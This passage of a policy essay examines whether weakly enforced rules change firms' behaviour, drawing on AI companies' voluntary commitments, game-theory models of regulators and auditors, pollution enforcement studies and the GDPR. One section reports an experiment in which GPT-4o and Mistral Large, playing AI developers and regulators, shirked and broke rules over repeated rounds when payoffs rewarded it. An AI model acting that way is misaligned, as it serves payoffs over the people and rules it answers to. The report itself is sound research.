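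Brito also rejects Wu's view that the only alternatives to threats are a premature rule or doing nothing, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry. He worries that officials who govern by threat avoid public comment and judicial review.

*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) reviews wider evidence that threats change companies' behavior, including studies of hedge funds, Swedish textile makers, breakfast cereals and internet platforms. Platforms are especially exposed because they profit from laws that shield them from liability for what users post, and governments could change those laws. Large companies can be vulnerable too. In 2025 the television network ABC took Jimmy Kimmel's show off the air after the FCC's chair publicly pressed it to. But officials often make threats in private, and studies are unlikely to include threats that companies quietly ignored, so this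 research may overstate how often threats work.

### What AI firms did after promising the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on safety testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments had no penalties, and the government set up no system to monitor compliance.

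Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

The scores were highest where compliance also served the companies. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. The eight companies that made image or audio models scored 84% on labeling AI-generated content and helping people recognize it. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the group that sets the main technical standard. Because a label is more useful when everyone uses the same format, their situation is similar to that of McAdams's drivers choosing a side of the road.

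Companies scored an average of only 17% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program to detect threats from its own staff. Strong security costs a lot and has few benefits that customers can see, so this looks like a problem that a focal point can't solve. The scores may understate companies' security, because companies have good reasons not to describe it in public and had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

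A score of 53% is also weak evidence of what the promises changed, because there is no score from before 2023 to compare it with. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies promised to do what they were already doing.

Fear of later enforcement could explain much of the rest. The companies had agreed to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House said it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". This resembles the situation in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which firms can coordinate, averaged 74% and the other companies averaged 41%, which also resembles the model. The companies could also be sued over their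 own promises, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue firms that mislead consumers about their practices.

The scoring ended three weeks before Donald Trump returned to office and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place. Scoring the same companies again on the same 30 questions would show whether their behavior outlasted the threat, and would test the expressive view better than the original scores did.

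### Safety frameworks and South Korea's year without fines

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. They had until the next summit, in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. Outsiders can easily check whether a company meets such a deadline, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows its framework when a release is at stake.

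Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories for a similar document. A framework that a large developer publishes today is therefore weak evidence that promises work without enforcement.

South Korea's AI Basic Act may provide a better test. It took effect on January 22, 2026, and its requirements include telling users when they are dealing with generative AI. The government announced beforehand that it would impose no fines for at least a year. Even after that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. With a 40% chance of proof, the expected penalty is under €8,000, far too little to matter to a large developer. The Korean law resembles the Swiss voting duty in this respect, and a developer that follows it in 2026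 probably does not do so out of fear of the fine.

The developer could still be preparing for a tougher law. Suppose building the required labels into a product costs 12 now or 20 in a hurry later, and the later cost is worth 16 today at a discount factor of 0.8. Acting early is then cheaper on average if the chance of serious penalties in the next round is above 75%, and a firm has little apparent reason to put the chance that high in South Korea. The firm probably labels its products everywhere because a stricter government requires it, so the most informative cases would be Korean companies that sell only at home.

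## The view that weak enforcement is worse than no rule

On this view, a rule that nobody enforces can leave the public worse off than no rule at all. People who think a law protects them may stop asking for one that would, and companies that obey the law may lose business to companies that ignore it.

### Laws that reassure the public

The American political scientist Murray Edelman made the argument about reassurance in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), and he reused the title for a chapter of *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He wanted to explain why people who would gain from strict regulation of business often stay quiet when they don't get it. He argued that people want both resources, such as lower prices, and symbols that suggest somebody has dealt with a threat. A law can give the public the symbol while the regulated companies keep the resources.

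Edelman (1973) argues in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that if private gas and electricity companies raised their rates every year or two without supervision, customers would protest and demand public ownership or tight regulation. When a state commission approves the same increases, few people protest. Edelman thought official approval prevented protest best when the facts were unclear and many people were anxious. Residents who ask for a traffic light know whether they got one, but few customers can work out what a fair electricity price would be. AI safety is more like electricity prices, since hardly any user can tell whether a company tested its model properly. Officials can reassure the public without lying, since Edelman believed that the most powerful symbols come from officials who believe in them.

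We can add this to the model of self-regulation in the previous section. There, a strict law was worth 100 to consumers and a campaign for it cost them 30, so the industry prevented the campaign with voluntary measures worth 70 to them, which cost it 42. Suppose the government now passes a law that it won't enforce, and consumers believe this law is worth 80 to them. They think a strict law would add only 20, less than the cost of a campaign, so they don't start one. The industry can then drop its voluntary measures and save the 42. Consumers get nothing, whereas with no law they would have had 70.

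The loss comes entirely from consumers' mistaken belief. If they think the unenforced law is worth 50, the industry has to provide only 20, and if they think it is worthless, the industry has to provide the full 70.

The argument is easy to apply to almost any regulator, which makes it hard to test. In Econlib's *a must read* (2010), a blogger used Edelman's idea of symbolic reassurance to dismiss Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau went on to make financial companies return billions of dollars to their customers. Most people believed that electricity would cost more without regulatory commissions, but Edelman thought that such benefits often turned out to be trivial or nonexistent, and he cited decades of studies that found the commissions did little for consumers. Still, a commission that does little may be better than none.

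### Companies that grow too big to ban

An unenforced rule also gives companies time to grow. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies start in a legal gray area, or break the law, and try to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If a regulator acts, the companies ask their users for political support.

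A 2016 draft of the article describes how Uber fought a 2015 plan by New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, to limit its growth. Uber offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

In the earlier examples, a regulator with a discount factor of 0.8 would carry out a threat only if it lost less than 80 by doing so. Suppose the regulator would lose 10 by banning a new AI product in its first year, and this loss doubles each year as more people come to depend on the product. The regulator would be willing to ban it in the first three years, when the loss is 10, 20 and 40, but not in the fifth, when the loss is 160. In the reputation models, a new official could make firms fear punishment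 again, but here a new official who banned the product would face the same angry users.

An unenforced rule can be worse than no rule because it keeps out competitors who obey it. The product's growth alone doesn't make the rule worse, since the product might have grown just as fast without it. Suppose ten million people want the product. With no rule, five companies might enter the market and get two million users each. If the government later wanted to suspend the most dangerous product, its users could switch to the other four. With an unenforced rule, four of the companies stay out and the fifth gets all ten million users, who would have no competing product to switch to.

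Firms that are already in the market can suffer too. Suppose two AI companies each earn 10 per round before compliance, which costs 12 per round. If only one complies, it loses 2 per round and eventually closes. If the regulator enforced the rule against both, they could both raise their prices to cover the cost. Without the rule, both would stay in business.

How often this happens is unclear, because the famous cases mostly involve companies that won. Pollman and Barry also mention ResponsibleOhio, a group that spent over $20 million on a failed initiative to legalize marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. Even Uber's victory was temporary, since New York's City Council voted in 2018 to cap ride-hailing cars. Pollman and Barry think the strategy suits well-funded companies that can grow quickly and are in close contact with their users, and the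 large chatbot companies fit that description.

Sometimes even a determined regulator can't keep the honest firms and exclude the others. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) show that when regulators can test a model's outputs but can't look inside it, incentives can separate the two groups perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

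Many ordinary rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a chatbot to answer at least 70% of questions correctly in English and in French. One model scores 90% in English and 55% in French, and another scores the reverse. Neither model complies, but a company that sends each question to one of them at random scores 72.5% in both languages. A test designed to exclude this company would also exclude an honest competitor whose single model scores 72.5% in both.

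### Regulators who may shirk

*Trust AI Regulation* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a game in which users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators decide whether to spend money on enforcement. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy.

A regulator receives a payoff of 4 when users adopt AI, for example because its funding grows with the industry. Enforcement reduces its payoff by 0.5 if AI is easy to evaluate and by 5 if it is hard. The table shows the regulator's payoff when developers build safe products.

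| | Users adopt AI whatever the regulator does | Users adopt AI only if the regulator enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator enforces at a cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Regulator enforces at a cost of 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Regulator does not enforce | 4 | 0 |

If users adopt AI regardless, the regulator always does better by not enforcing. Developers then build unsafe products, however large the punishment, because the regulator doesn't carry it out. Users all adopt these products if they still benefit from them, and none do if the products harm them.

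If users check the regulator's record first, a regulator that doesn't enforce loses its payoff of 4, so it enforces when doing so costs 0.5. A developer then earns 3.5 from a safe product and 2.5 from an unsafe one that the regulator punishes, so it builds safely. Trust therefore survives when users check the record and enforcement costs little. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing and earns nothing by not enforcing, so it doesn't enforce, and trust fails even though users check the record.

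Alalawi and colleagues also modeled a government that rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. This sometimes produced cycles in which regulators enforced to earn the reward, developers became safe, regulators stopped enforcing because they had nobody left to catch, and developers became unsafe again.

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, found a similar problem with private auditors of AI companies. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor 1 more than a superficial one, and companies behave safely whenever they see that their auditor is thorough. A thorough auditor then never finds violations, so it loses 1 if the government pays only for violations found. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless the government finds that it missed a violation. With a payment of 2, a thorough auditor earns 1, while a superficial one earns nothing if the government discovers a violation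 it missed. The government therefore still has to do some monitoring itself.

In the game with users and regulators, a regulator that never enforces has the same effect as no regulator, so the model doesn't show that weak enforcement is worse than no rule. It does if we add Edelman's reassured public. Suppose an unsafe product harms each user by 0.4. Without a regulator, cautious users would stay away and lose nothing. If an unenforced law convinces them that the product is safe, they adopt it and lose 0.4 each. But if the unsafe product is worth 0.8 to them, they would have adopted it anyway, so the false reassurance doesn't harm them.

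Attentive users may also be rare. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots before any AI regulator had a record for them to check. Large business customers are more likely to be attentive, because they can pay somebody to find out what an agency has done.

### Language models in the same game

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation*, gave the three roles to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large did in others. The agents couldn't communicate, but in the longer, ten-round games they could react to each other's earlier moves.

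When GPT-4o played, developers and regulators mostly cooperated at first but became less cooperative over the ten rounds, while users showed little trust from the start. This pattern held whether enforcement costs were low or high. When Mistral Large played, trust and cooperation fell at first, then rose after a few rounds.

The GPT-4o result may not show that compliance decays when regulators stop enforcing. The payoffs often rewarded shirking and rule-breaking anyway, so the agents may simply have learned which choices had the highest payoffs. In single-round games, making users' trust depend on the regulator's record increased trust with GPT-4o and reduced it with Mistral Large. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing a group of participants for an experiment. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may play differently. The experiment provides little evidence of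 how a company with lawyers and shareholders would behave, but it may be useful if agencies or companies start asking such models for advice on enforcement.

### Companies that can move abroad

An AI company can respond to a rule by moving the regulated activity to another country and still selling the product to its original customers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe this as a game in three steps. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply, evade the rule by moving, or leave the market. The government can then tolerate evasion or extend its law to activities abroad, and the steps can repeat.

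For example, Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defense, and still offered Google Books in Europe. AI companies may be able to do something similar, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

Suppose compliance costs 12 and moving costs 5. If the company moves and the government then extends its law, the company pays both. Moving is cheaper on average if the chance of an extension is below about 58%. A government that has tolerated evasion can therefore cause more of it. If the government doesn't extend its law, the company saves 7 and can share some of this with the host country. Lancieri and colleagues argue that companies can encourage countries to keep their rules weak in this way, and cite Ireland's history of low taxes and light regulation as an example.

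In this case, a tolerated violation is clearly worse than no rule, because without the rule the company would have had no reason to move. After the move, the original country still gets the product but has lost the offices and computers its authorities could have inspected or seized.

Lancieri and colleagues note, however, that evasion seems to be fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond. Their model is verbal and has no payoffs, so it gives possible outcomes but not their likelihoods. When several countries regulate, they may keep separate rules, agree on common ones, or end up with products that work only in some places. Companies may also adopt one large market's rules everywhere (the Brussels effect). Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation for AI, with occasional cooperation, and they see a risk that companies will play governments off against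 each other until safety rules weaken everywhere.

### Violations that come back in a new form

A company may also stay where it is and change how it breaks the rule. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that chooses how well it can detect harmful conduct and a firm that can redesign the conduct after a sanction, which forces the regulator to detect the new version from scratch. If the law limits the size of sanctions, the game has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, it does harm until the regulator recognizes it, or it keeps redesigning forever.

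A simplified numerical version shows why. Suppose the firm gains 12 in each round in which it violates the rule. If the regulator detects the violation, the firm pays a fine of 20 and can either stop or spend 10 on a redesign. The firm's discount factor is 0.9.

| Chance of detection per round | What the firm does | Average number of cases in ten rounds | Average number of harmful rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
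| 10% | Redesigns every time | 1 | 10 |
| 30% | Redesigns every time | 3 | 10 |
| 40% | Stops after the first fine | 1 | 2.5 |
| 65% | Complies from the start | 0 | 0 |

At a 30% detection rate, fines and redesigns cost the firm an average of 0.3 × 30 = 9 per round, which is less than the 12 it gains. At 40% they cost 12, so the firm has no reason to redesign, but it still violates the rule until the first fine because 0.4 × 20 is only 8. The firm's behavior changes at a detection rate of about 36%. An agency that raises its detection rate from 10% to 30% triples its workload and prevents no harm, which Jin and colleagues call congestion.

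Firms can use AI too. If it cuts the cost of a redesign from 10 to 2, the firm keeps redesigning until the detection rate reaches about 54%. Monitoring software also produces false alarms, which human staff must check. Suppose the software flags all 10 real violations and 5% of 1,000 lawful products, which makes 60 cases. If the staff can check only 30, they miss half of the violations on average. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would let them check every case.

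All of this assumes that sanctions can't rise much. With a fine of 100, the firm would comply from the start at a detection rate of 12%. *Profitable misconduct* (2026) adds another reason to the limits on fines in the first section, which is that authorities worry about harming innocent people who depend on the company. This probably applies to the largest AI companies.

The agency in this model chooses its detection technology once and does not change it. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result in another inspection game. The regulator there has an incentive to keep gathering data, so it stays vigilant and the rate of violations falls. If new violations resemble past ones, an agency that learns from each case may therefore need less investment than the table suggests.

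### Weak rules that a regulator enforces strictly

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is about low standards, which the regulator in its model enforces strictly, although its title seems to describe the problem in this section.

In the model, one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a specific use, such as medical advice. Both can spend money on safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. If the companies split the revenue equally and have the simplest costs in the paper, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875.

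Now suppose the regulator requires the second company to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The first company can stop spending on safety, because the second has to reach 0.49 anyway to sell anything. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the first company's profit rises to 0.245, and the second's falls to about 0.005. Without the rule, the first company would not stop spending, because the second would add only its usual 0.25 and the product would earn much less.

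If everyone knew that the regulator would never enforce the standard, each company would go back to adding 0.25. So in this model, strict enforcement of the weak rule causes the damage, and leaving the rule unenforced would prevent it.

The damage is also easy to avoid. Laufer and colleagues prove that the rule can't backfire if the standard at least matches the level the companies would reach without it. Requiring 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the second doubles safety, and with an equal split it raises both companies' profits to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to spend more on safety but couldn't hold it to a promise, and the rule solves that problem. The model is therefore a reason not to regulate only the companies that adapt AI systems, but it isn't a reason to avoid regulation altogether.

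### Whether a weak rule leads to a stronger one

The main reply to the pessimists is that governments often start with a weak rule and strengthen it when they see how firms get around it. Lancieri and colleagues give two examples. Antitrust laws at first covered only violations inside a country, but as international cartels grew, American and European authorities began to apply them to agreements made anywhere that raised prices at home. When a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over such data wherever they store it, if investigators have a warrant or subpoena.

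Neither these successes nor the failures of Edelman's utility commissions show how often weak rules grow stronger. But the Microsoft ruling made it publicly clear that the old law did not cover emails stored abroad, so nobody could take false comfort from that law, whereas a gas company's customers couldn't see whether the commission was doing its job. A weak rule therefore seems more likely to lead to a stronger one when its failure is easy to see.

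In the redesign model, a first increase in detection is useful only if the government keeps going, and the early results give it little reason to. Suppose an agency raises its detection rate by ten percentage points a year, starting at 10%. In the third year, it has three times as many cases as in the first, but the firm does just as much harm. A finance minister might reasonably conclude that the agency is wasting money and cut its budget, one year before the detection rate would have reached 40% and the firm would have started to give up after its first fine.

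Legislators who can pass only a weak AI law could therefore begin with compulsory reporting of safety tests and incidents, and require the agency to publish what it did about each violation. The American toxic-release figures gave investors and campaigners information they could act on, even though many of the releases were legal. If a law set a strict safety standard without requiring reporting, and the agency didn't enforce it, the public would have no easy way to find out.

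## What firms do when enforcement rises or falls

The four views disagree first about whether firms respond to the enforcement they see. Testing this requires a record of what firms did in the months when no inspector came, which nobody has for most industries, including AI. American paper mills are an exception because they have to report every month what they discharge into rivers, so economists can see the violations that regulators ignored as well as the ones they punished.

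### One fine and the mills nearby

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit set numerical limits on two common pollutants, and almost half of the mills exceeded a limit at least once. The authorities recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, which is about one fine for every 18 violations and $2,700 per violation.

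Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely mills in the same state were to violate their permits after each fine, and how likely they would have been without it. A single fine cut violations across the state by about 64% in the following year. The reduction in the second year was about 27%, but that estimate is statistically uncertain. A much cruder check, comparing the years after a fine with other years, gives a difference of 62%.

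In this industry, general deterrence accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbors. Including the extra effect on that mill raised the total reduction only to 67%, and that effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Whether a regulator imposed a fine mattered much more than the size of the fine. Doubling the money that an authority collected in fines was estimated to reduce violations by about 7%. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. This is evidence against relying on letters alone, but warnings can still be useful. In Nyborg and Telle's model, they help by reducing the number of prosecutions a regulator has to bring, not by frightening firms.

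These results fit the first view's account of how firms learn, and the fading effect resembles residual deterrence. But they don't fit the harshest version of that view, in which a regulator that gives way once can never regain its reputation. A single fine improved compliance at mills across the state, even though the authorities left most violations unpunished.

The evidence from the mills also supports the second view's claim that a few sanctions can achieve a lot, but not Harrington's explanation for it, under which a mill with a clean record has no reason to change when its neighbor is fined. With only 24 fines in the data, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate extra effect on the fined mills.

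This evidence comes from mills' own reports, and a fine might have led them to falsify those reports. Shimshack and Ward checked this by looking at reports from the year after a fine, and found no significant difference between months with an inspector on site and months without one. Employees who falsify reports also risk prison.

### Repeat offenders and everybody else

American regulators usually punish repeat offenders more harshly. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) asked whether this prevents the most violations for the money. They studied 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 states from 2000 to 2006, counting only serious breaches of water pollution limits. Roughly one in five plants were frequent violators, which they defined as having four or more months of violation over about seven years.

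The estimates of how plants react to a stronger threat are based on the fines that each state had recently imposed on other plants. Those fines predict what a plant can expect to pay for its own violation, but the plant's own behavior doesn't determine them. The table applies the estimates to a 10% increase in the average fine, which counts unpunished violations as fines of zero.

| Per 1,000 months of plant operation | Frequent violators | Infrequent violators |
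|---|---|---|
| Violations | 130.7 | 4.1 |
| Average fine per violation | $3,076 | $498 |
| Violations prevented by fines 10% higher | 1.1 | 0.056 |
| Extra fines the regulator has to impose | $36,500 | $173 |
| Extra fines per violation prevented | $33,300 | $3,100 |

The higher fine prevents 1.1 violations by frequent violators and only 0.056 by infrequent violators. But the regulator has to keep carrying out its threat against frequent violators, and it seldom has to do so against plants that almost never break the rules. If enforcement costs rise in proportion to fines, as Shimshack and Ward assume, each dollar an agency spends on infrequent violators prevents more than ten times as many violations as a dollar spent on frequent violators.

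This is the best evidence that a threat costs a regulator little if it rarely has to be carried out. It conflicts with Harrington's advice to let first offenders off, but less than it seems to. Shimshack and Ward treat a plant's type as fixed, so their model leaves out a plant's incentive to escape close watch by complying. They suggest only that regulators may have gone too far in sparing one group and punishing the other, and they do not recommend equal fines for both.

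### Leverage in the laboratory

Real inspection records seldom show what firms did when nobody checked, so Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student made 61 choices between complying and violating. The lightly watched group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, compared with 50% and 300 for the closely watched group. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round, which stands in for a discount factor of 0.9.

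The experimenters varied the cost of compliance and the chance that a closely watched student would return to the other group after passing an inspection. The table shows behavior in the closely watched group, where the expected fine was 150.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after a passed inspection | Predicted compliance | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 78% |
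| 100 | 90% | 100% | 82% |
| 200 | 10% | 0% | 51% |
| 200 | 90% | 100% | 63% |
| 375 | 10% | 0% | 19% |
| 375 | 90% | 0% | 36% |

The rows with a cost of 200 test enforcement leverage, because complying costs more than the expected fine and only the prospect of release can make it worthwhile. A better chance of release should have raised compliance from 0% to 100%, but compliance rose from 51% to 63%. The gap between the two rates widened somewhat with experience, to 53% and 71% in the last three of the seven games each student played.

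Cason and Gangadharan explain this with bounded rationality, meaning that people reason imperfectly. In their model, people usually pick the better plan, and they make fewer mistakes when a mistake would lower their payoff more. The probability of choosing a plan with expected payoff *U* is proportional to exp(*U*/μ), where μ measures how random the choices are. When μ is close to zero, almost everyone picks the best plan, and when it is very large, people choose almost at random.

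With a cost of 100 and a 10% chance of release, a student in the closely watched group can expect about 3,125 in experimental money from complying only while closely watched, 3,000 from always complying and 2,500 from always violating. With μ estimated at 976, the model gives these strategies probabilities of about 41%, 37% and 22%. Only the last involves violating in that group, so the model predicts a violation rate of 22% there, which matches the observed rate. Using the same μ, the model predicted every violation rate in the six main versions of the game to within 14 percentage points. Risk aversion, the obvious rival explanation, added no explanatory power.

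Harrington's cheapest schemes make compliance only slightly better for the firm than violation, so people who make mistakes of this kind would comply only about half the time. In the earlier worked example, complying under close watch cost the firm 444 and violating cost it 500. If the firm's errors were as large relative to the fine as the students' were, it would comply under close watch about 60% of the time instead of always. For leverage to work on real people, the regulator needs a bigger margin between the two costs, which means more inspections or higher fines.

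The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that compliance ends abruptly at a threshold, as it does in the reputation models. If firms choose as noisily as the students did, compliance would decline gradually on both sides of the threshold, and a regulator might take a long time to notice that its threat was failing.

### When the inspectors stay at home

Enforcement sometimes drops suddenly for reasons unrelated to firms' behavior. At the end of 2018, a US federal government shutdown left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with fewer than 1,000 of its more than 14,000 staff for 30 days. Pollution limits and fines stayed the same, but federal inspections stopped. *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020) compared coal-fired power plants during those 30 days with the same plants on the same dates in the previous five winters, controlling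 for weather and electricity output.

When EPA inspections stopped during a government shutdown, satellite readings of particles in the air within three kilometers of coal plants rose by about 15%. Emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides didn't change significantly. Instruments at the plants measure those two gases continuously and report to the EPA, so the regulator could still detect an increase later. Zhang and colleagues concluded that plants had temporarily switched off their particle controls. The published version of the study, described in E&E News' *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, covers nearly 200 plants and found that particles rose by 15% to 19%.

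Satellites measure haze, not chimney emissions, and higher emissions don't necessarily violate a plant's permit. The contrast between pollutants still makes the result persuasive, because an unusual winter that increased particles would probably have affected the gases too.

Many plants seem to have become less careful within a month of the inspectors leaving, which is a problem for the view that rules work without enforcement. American limits on particle pollution were decades old, so the plants had had plenty of time to adopt them as normal practice. The plants learned from the news that no inspectors were coming, so they didn't need to see a series of violations go unpunished, as firms do in the reputation models. The mills could only guess whether the next fine was near, and that uncertainty kept them careful for a year or more.

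The EPA announced a longer relaxation of enforcement on March 26, 2020. It said it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring and reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. The policy lasted until August. *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) compared counties that had six or more sites on the federal list of toxic polluters with counties that had fewer. After the announcement, fine-particle pollution rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic meter, or roughly a tenth, in the first group relative to the second.

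Andrew Wheeler, then head of the EPA, rejected the study, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. It is weaker evidence than the shutdown study because the announcement came just as the country was locking down, and industrial counties may have differed from others in how much traffic and work continued. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and, using mobile phone data, for how far people traveled, but these adjustments may not capture all the differences. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* found signs that California's oil industry polluted as much during the state's lockdown as before it, but too little evidence to say the same of manufacturing.

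*More Permission to Pollute*, an analysis by EDGI, a network of researchers who track US environmental data, found that few facilities claimed the COVID exemption, but a significant share failed to report anyway. Some were probably short of staff. Others may have read a limited offer of leniency as a general one, as the first view would predict. Announced leniency should do little harm to a regulator's reputation if firms respect its limits, but here many apparently did not. The missing reports also leave researchers and the EPA with less evidence of what happened to pollution.

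### Websites after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It is a better parallel for AI regulation than river pollution, because it covers thousands of digital businesses inside and outside Europe and its requirements are open to interpretation. Researchers can also observe part of the compliance from outside, because software can count a web page's connections to other companies that place ads or record what visitors do.

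Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, counted the outside companies used by more than 27,000 popular websites, visiting each site 14 times between May and December 2018 as if from France. Just before the GDPR's enforcement deadline in May, the average site used 14.5 outside companies. A week after the deadline, the average had fallen 15% to 12.4, and three quarters of that fall came within days of the deadline. By December, the average was 14.9, slightly higher than at the start.

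In the meantime, regulators had criticized the industry's practices in several reports but imposed no fines on it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, the small files that let companies recognize a browser. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), a privacy campaign group's analysis of official statistics, found that only 1.3% of all cases before national authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands.

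On the first view, websites feared the new law, cut back, saw nobody punished and resumed their old practices. The details mostly fit this explanation. Use of advertising companies, which regulators had criticized most, fell by 24% and was still 6% below its starting level in December. Sites with few European visitors cut more than sites with many, and Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site with few European visitors earns little from Europe but exposes all of its revenue to a fine. This pattern and the rush at the deadline look more like fear of a penalty than a new sense of what is proper, so they give little support to the third view.

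However, the rebound may partly reflect growth that began before the law. Websites' use of outside companies had already grown by 6% in the year before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group that the law left untouched. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) used a control group. In May 2018, the number of trackers per site fell slightly in the affected group and rose slightly in the control group. It then rose in both, to about 25 and 22 respectively by December 2019. So the law may have kept the number lower than it would otherwise have been, despite the increase.

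More frequent fines would not have been enough by themselves either. Research that Johnson and colleagues cite found that ad prices fall by about half without cookies that identify the visitor. If a site earns 100 a year, all from such ads, giving up the cookies would cost it around 50, while the largest possible fine is 4. The site would earn more by keeping the cookies even if it had to pay the maximum fine every year, unless a regulator could also order it to stop. This may be why so many sites chose the cheaper response of asking visitors for consent in a way that made refusal difficult.

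The effect on visitors gives the fourth view some support. Hu and Sastry (2019), in *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR*, found that the number of outside companies on the 500 most popular sites fell by more than 10%. But a year of real browsing by 16 people in Britain and China showed no material long-term reduction in cookies from outside companies. Accepting the default settings on sites that offered a choice usually stored more cookies than visiting sites with no notice. This is close to Edelman's idea of symbolic reassurance, because the banners seem to give people control while they receive more cookies. The sites with the most cookies may simply have been the ones that put up such banners, though.

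Large companies benefited from the law at first. A week after the deadline, the market for these outside services was 17% more concentrated, mainly because websites kept Google and Facebook and dropped smaller suppliers. Concentration fell back as compliance did, so weak enforcement did not cause the increase. The effect lasted mainly in advertising, where the market was still 6.3% more concentrated in December. A more recent review, *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), finds that persistent tracking has decreased in the EU, but that the overall structure of the tracking industry is largely unaffected, with fewer and larger companies dominating it.

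The share of cases that end in a fine is also a poor guide to how firms see a regulator. France fined companies in only 0.10% of its cases, one of the lowest rates in Europe, yet it imposed the cookie fines on Google and Amazon. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine on their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said a fine on another organization would influence their company too. The survey collected opinions, and noyb campaigns for more fines, but the small gap between the two percentages closely matches what happened at the paper mills.

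### From paper mills to AI developers

A regulator with few targets can build a reputation, as the authorities overseeing the mills did with an average of only about nine mills each. An AI regulator differs from these authorities in other ways.

Mills break their limits often and measurably, so the authority has regular chances to show that it is serious. Suppose that six AI developers each break a rule once every two years, and the regulator fines one violation in 18, as the mills' authorities did. It would impose a fine about every six years, but the effect of a fine on the mills had largely worn off after two. To fine a developer every two years, the regulator would have to punish one violation in six. A regulator that sees fewer violations has to punish a larger share of them to fine firms as often.

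A plant can also improve its record quickly by paying more attention to training and maintenance, so the modest fines in these studies only had to outweigh modest costs. Delaying a release by several months costs a developer much more, so it probably responds less to a fine that is the same share of its revenue. The cookie rules are the closer comparison on this point.

Punishing the developer also costs more. Shimshack and Ward's ten-to-one advantage assumes that small sanctions are cheap to impose, but a first case against a large AI company would probably go to court even if the fine were small. Delay is also a problem. The mills were fined on average a little over five months after the violation, whereas websites waited two and a half years for the first cookie fine.

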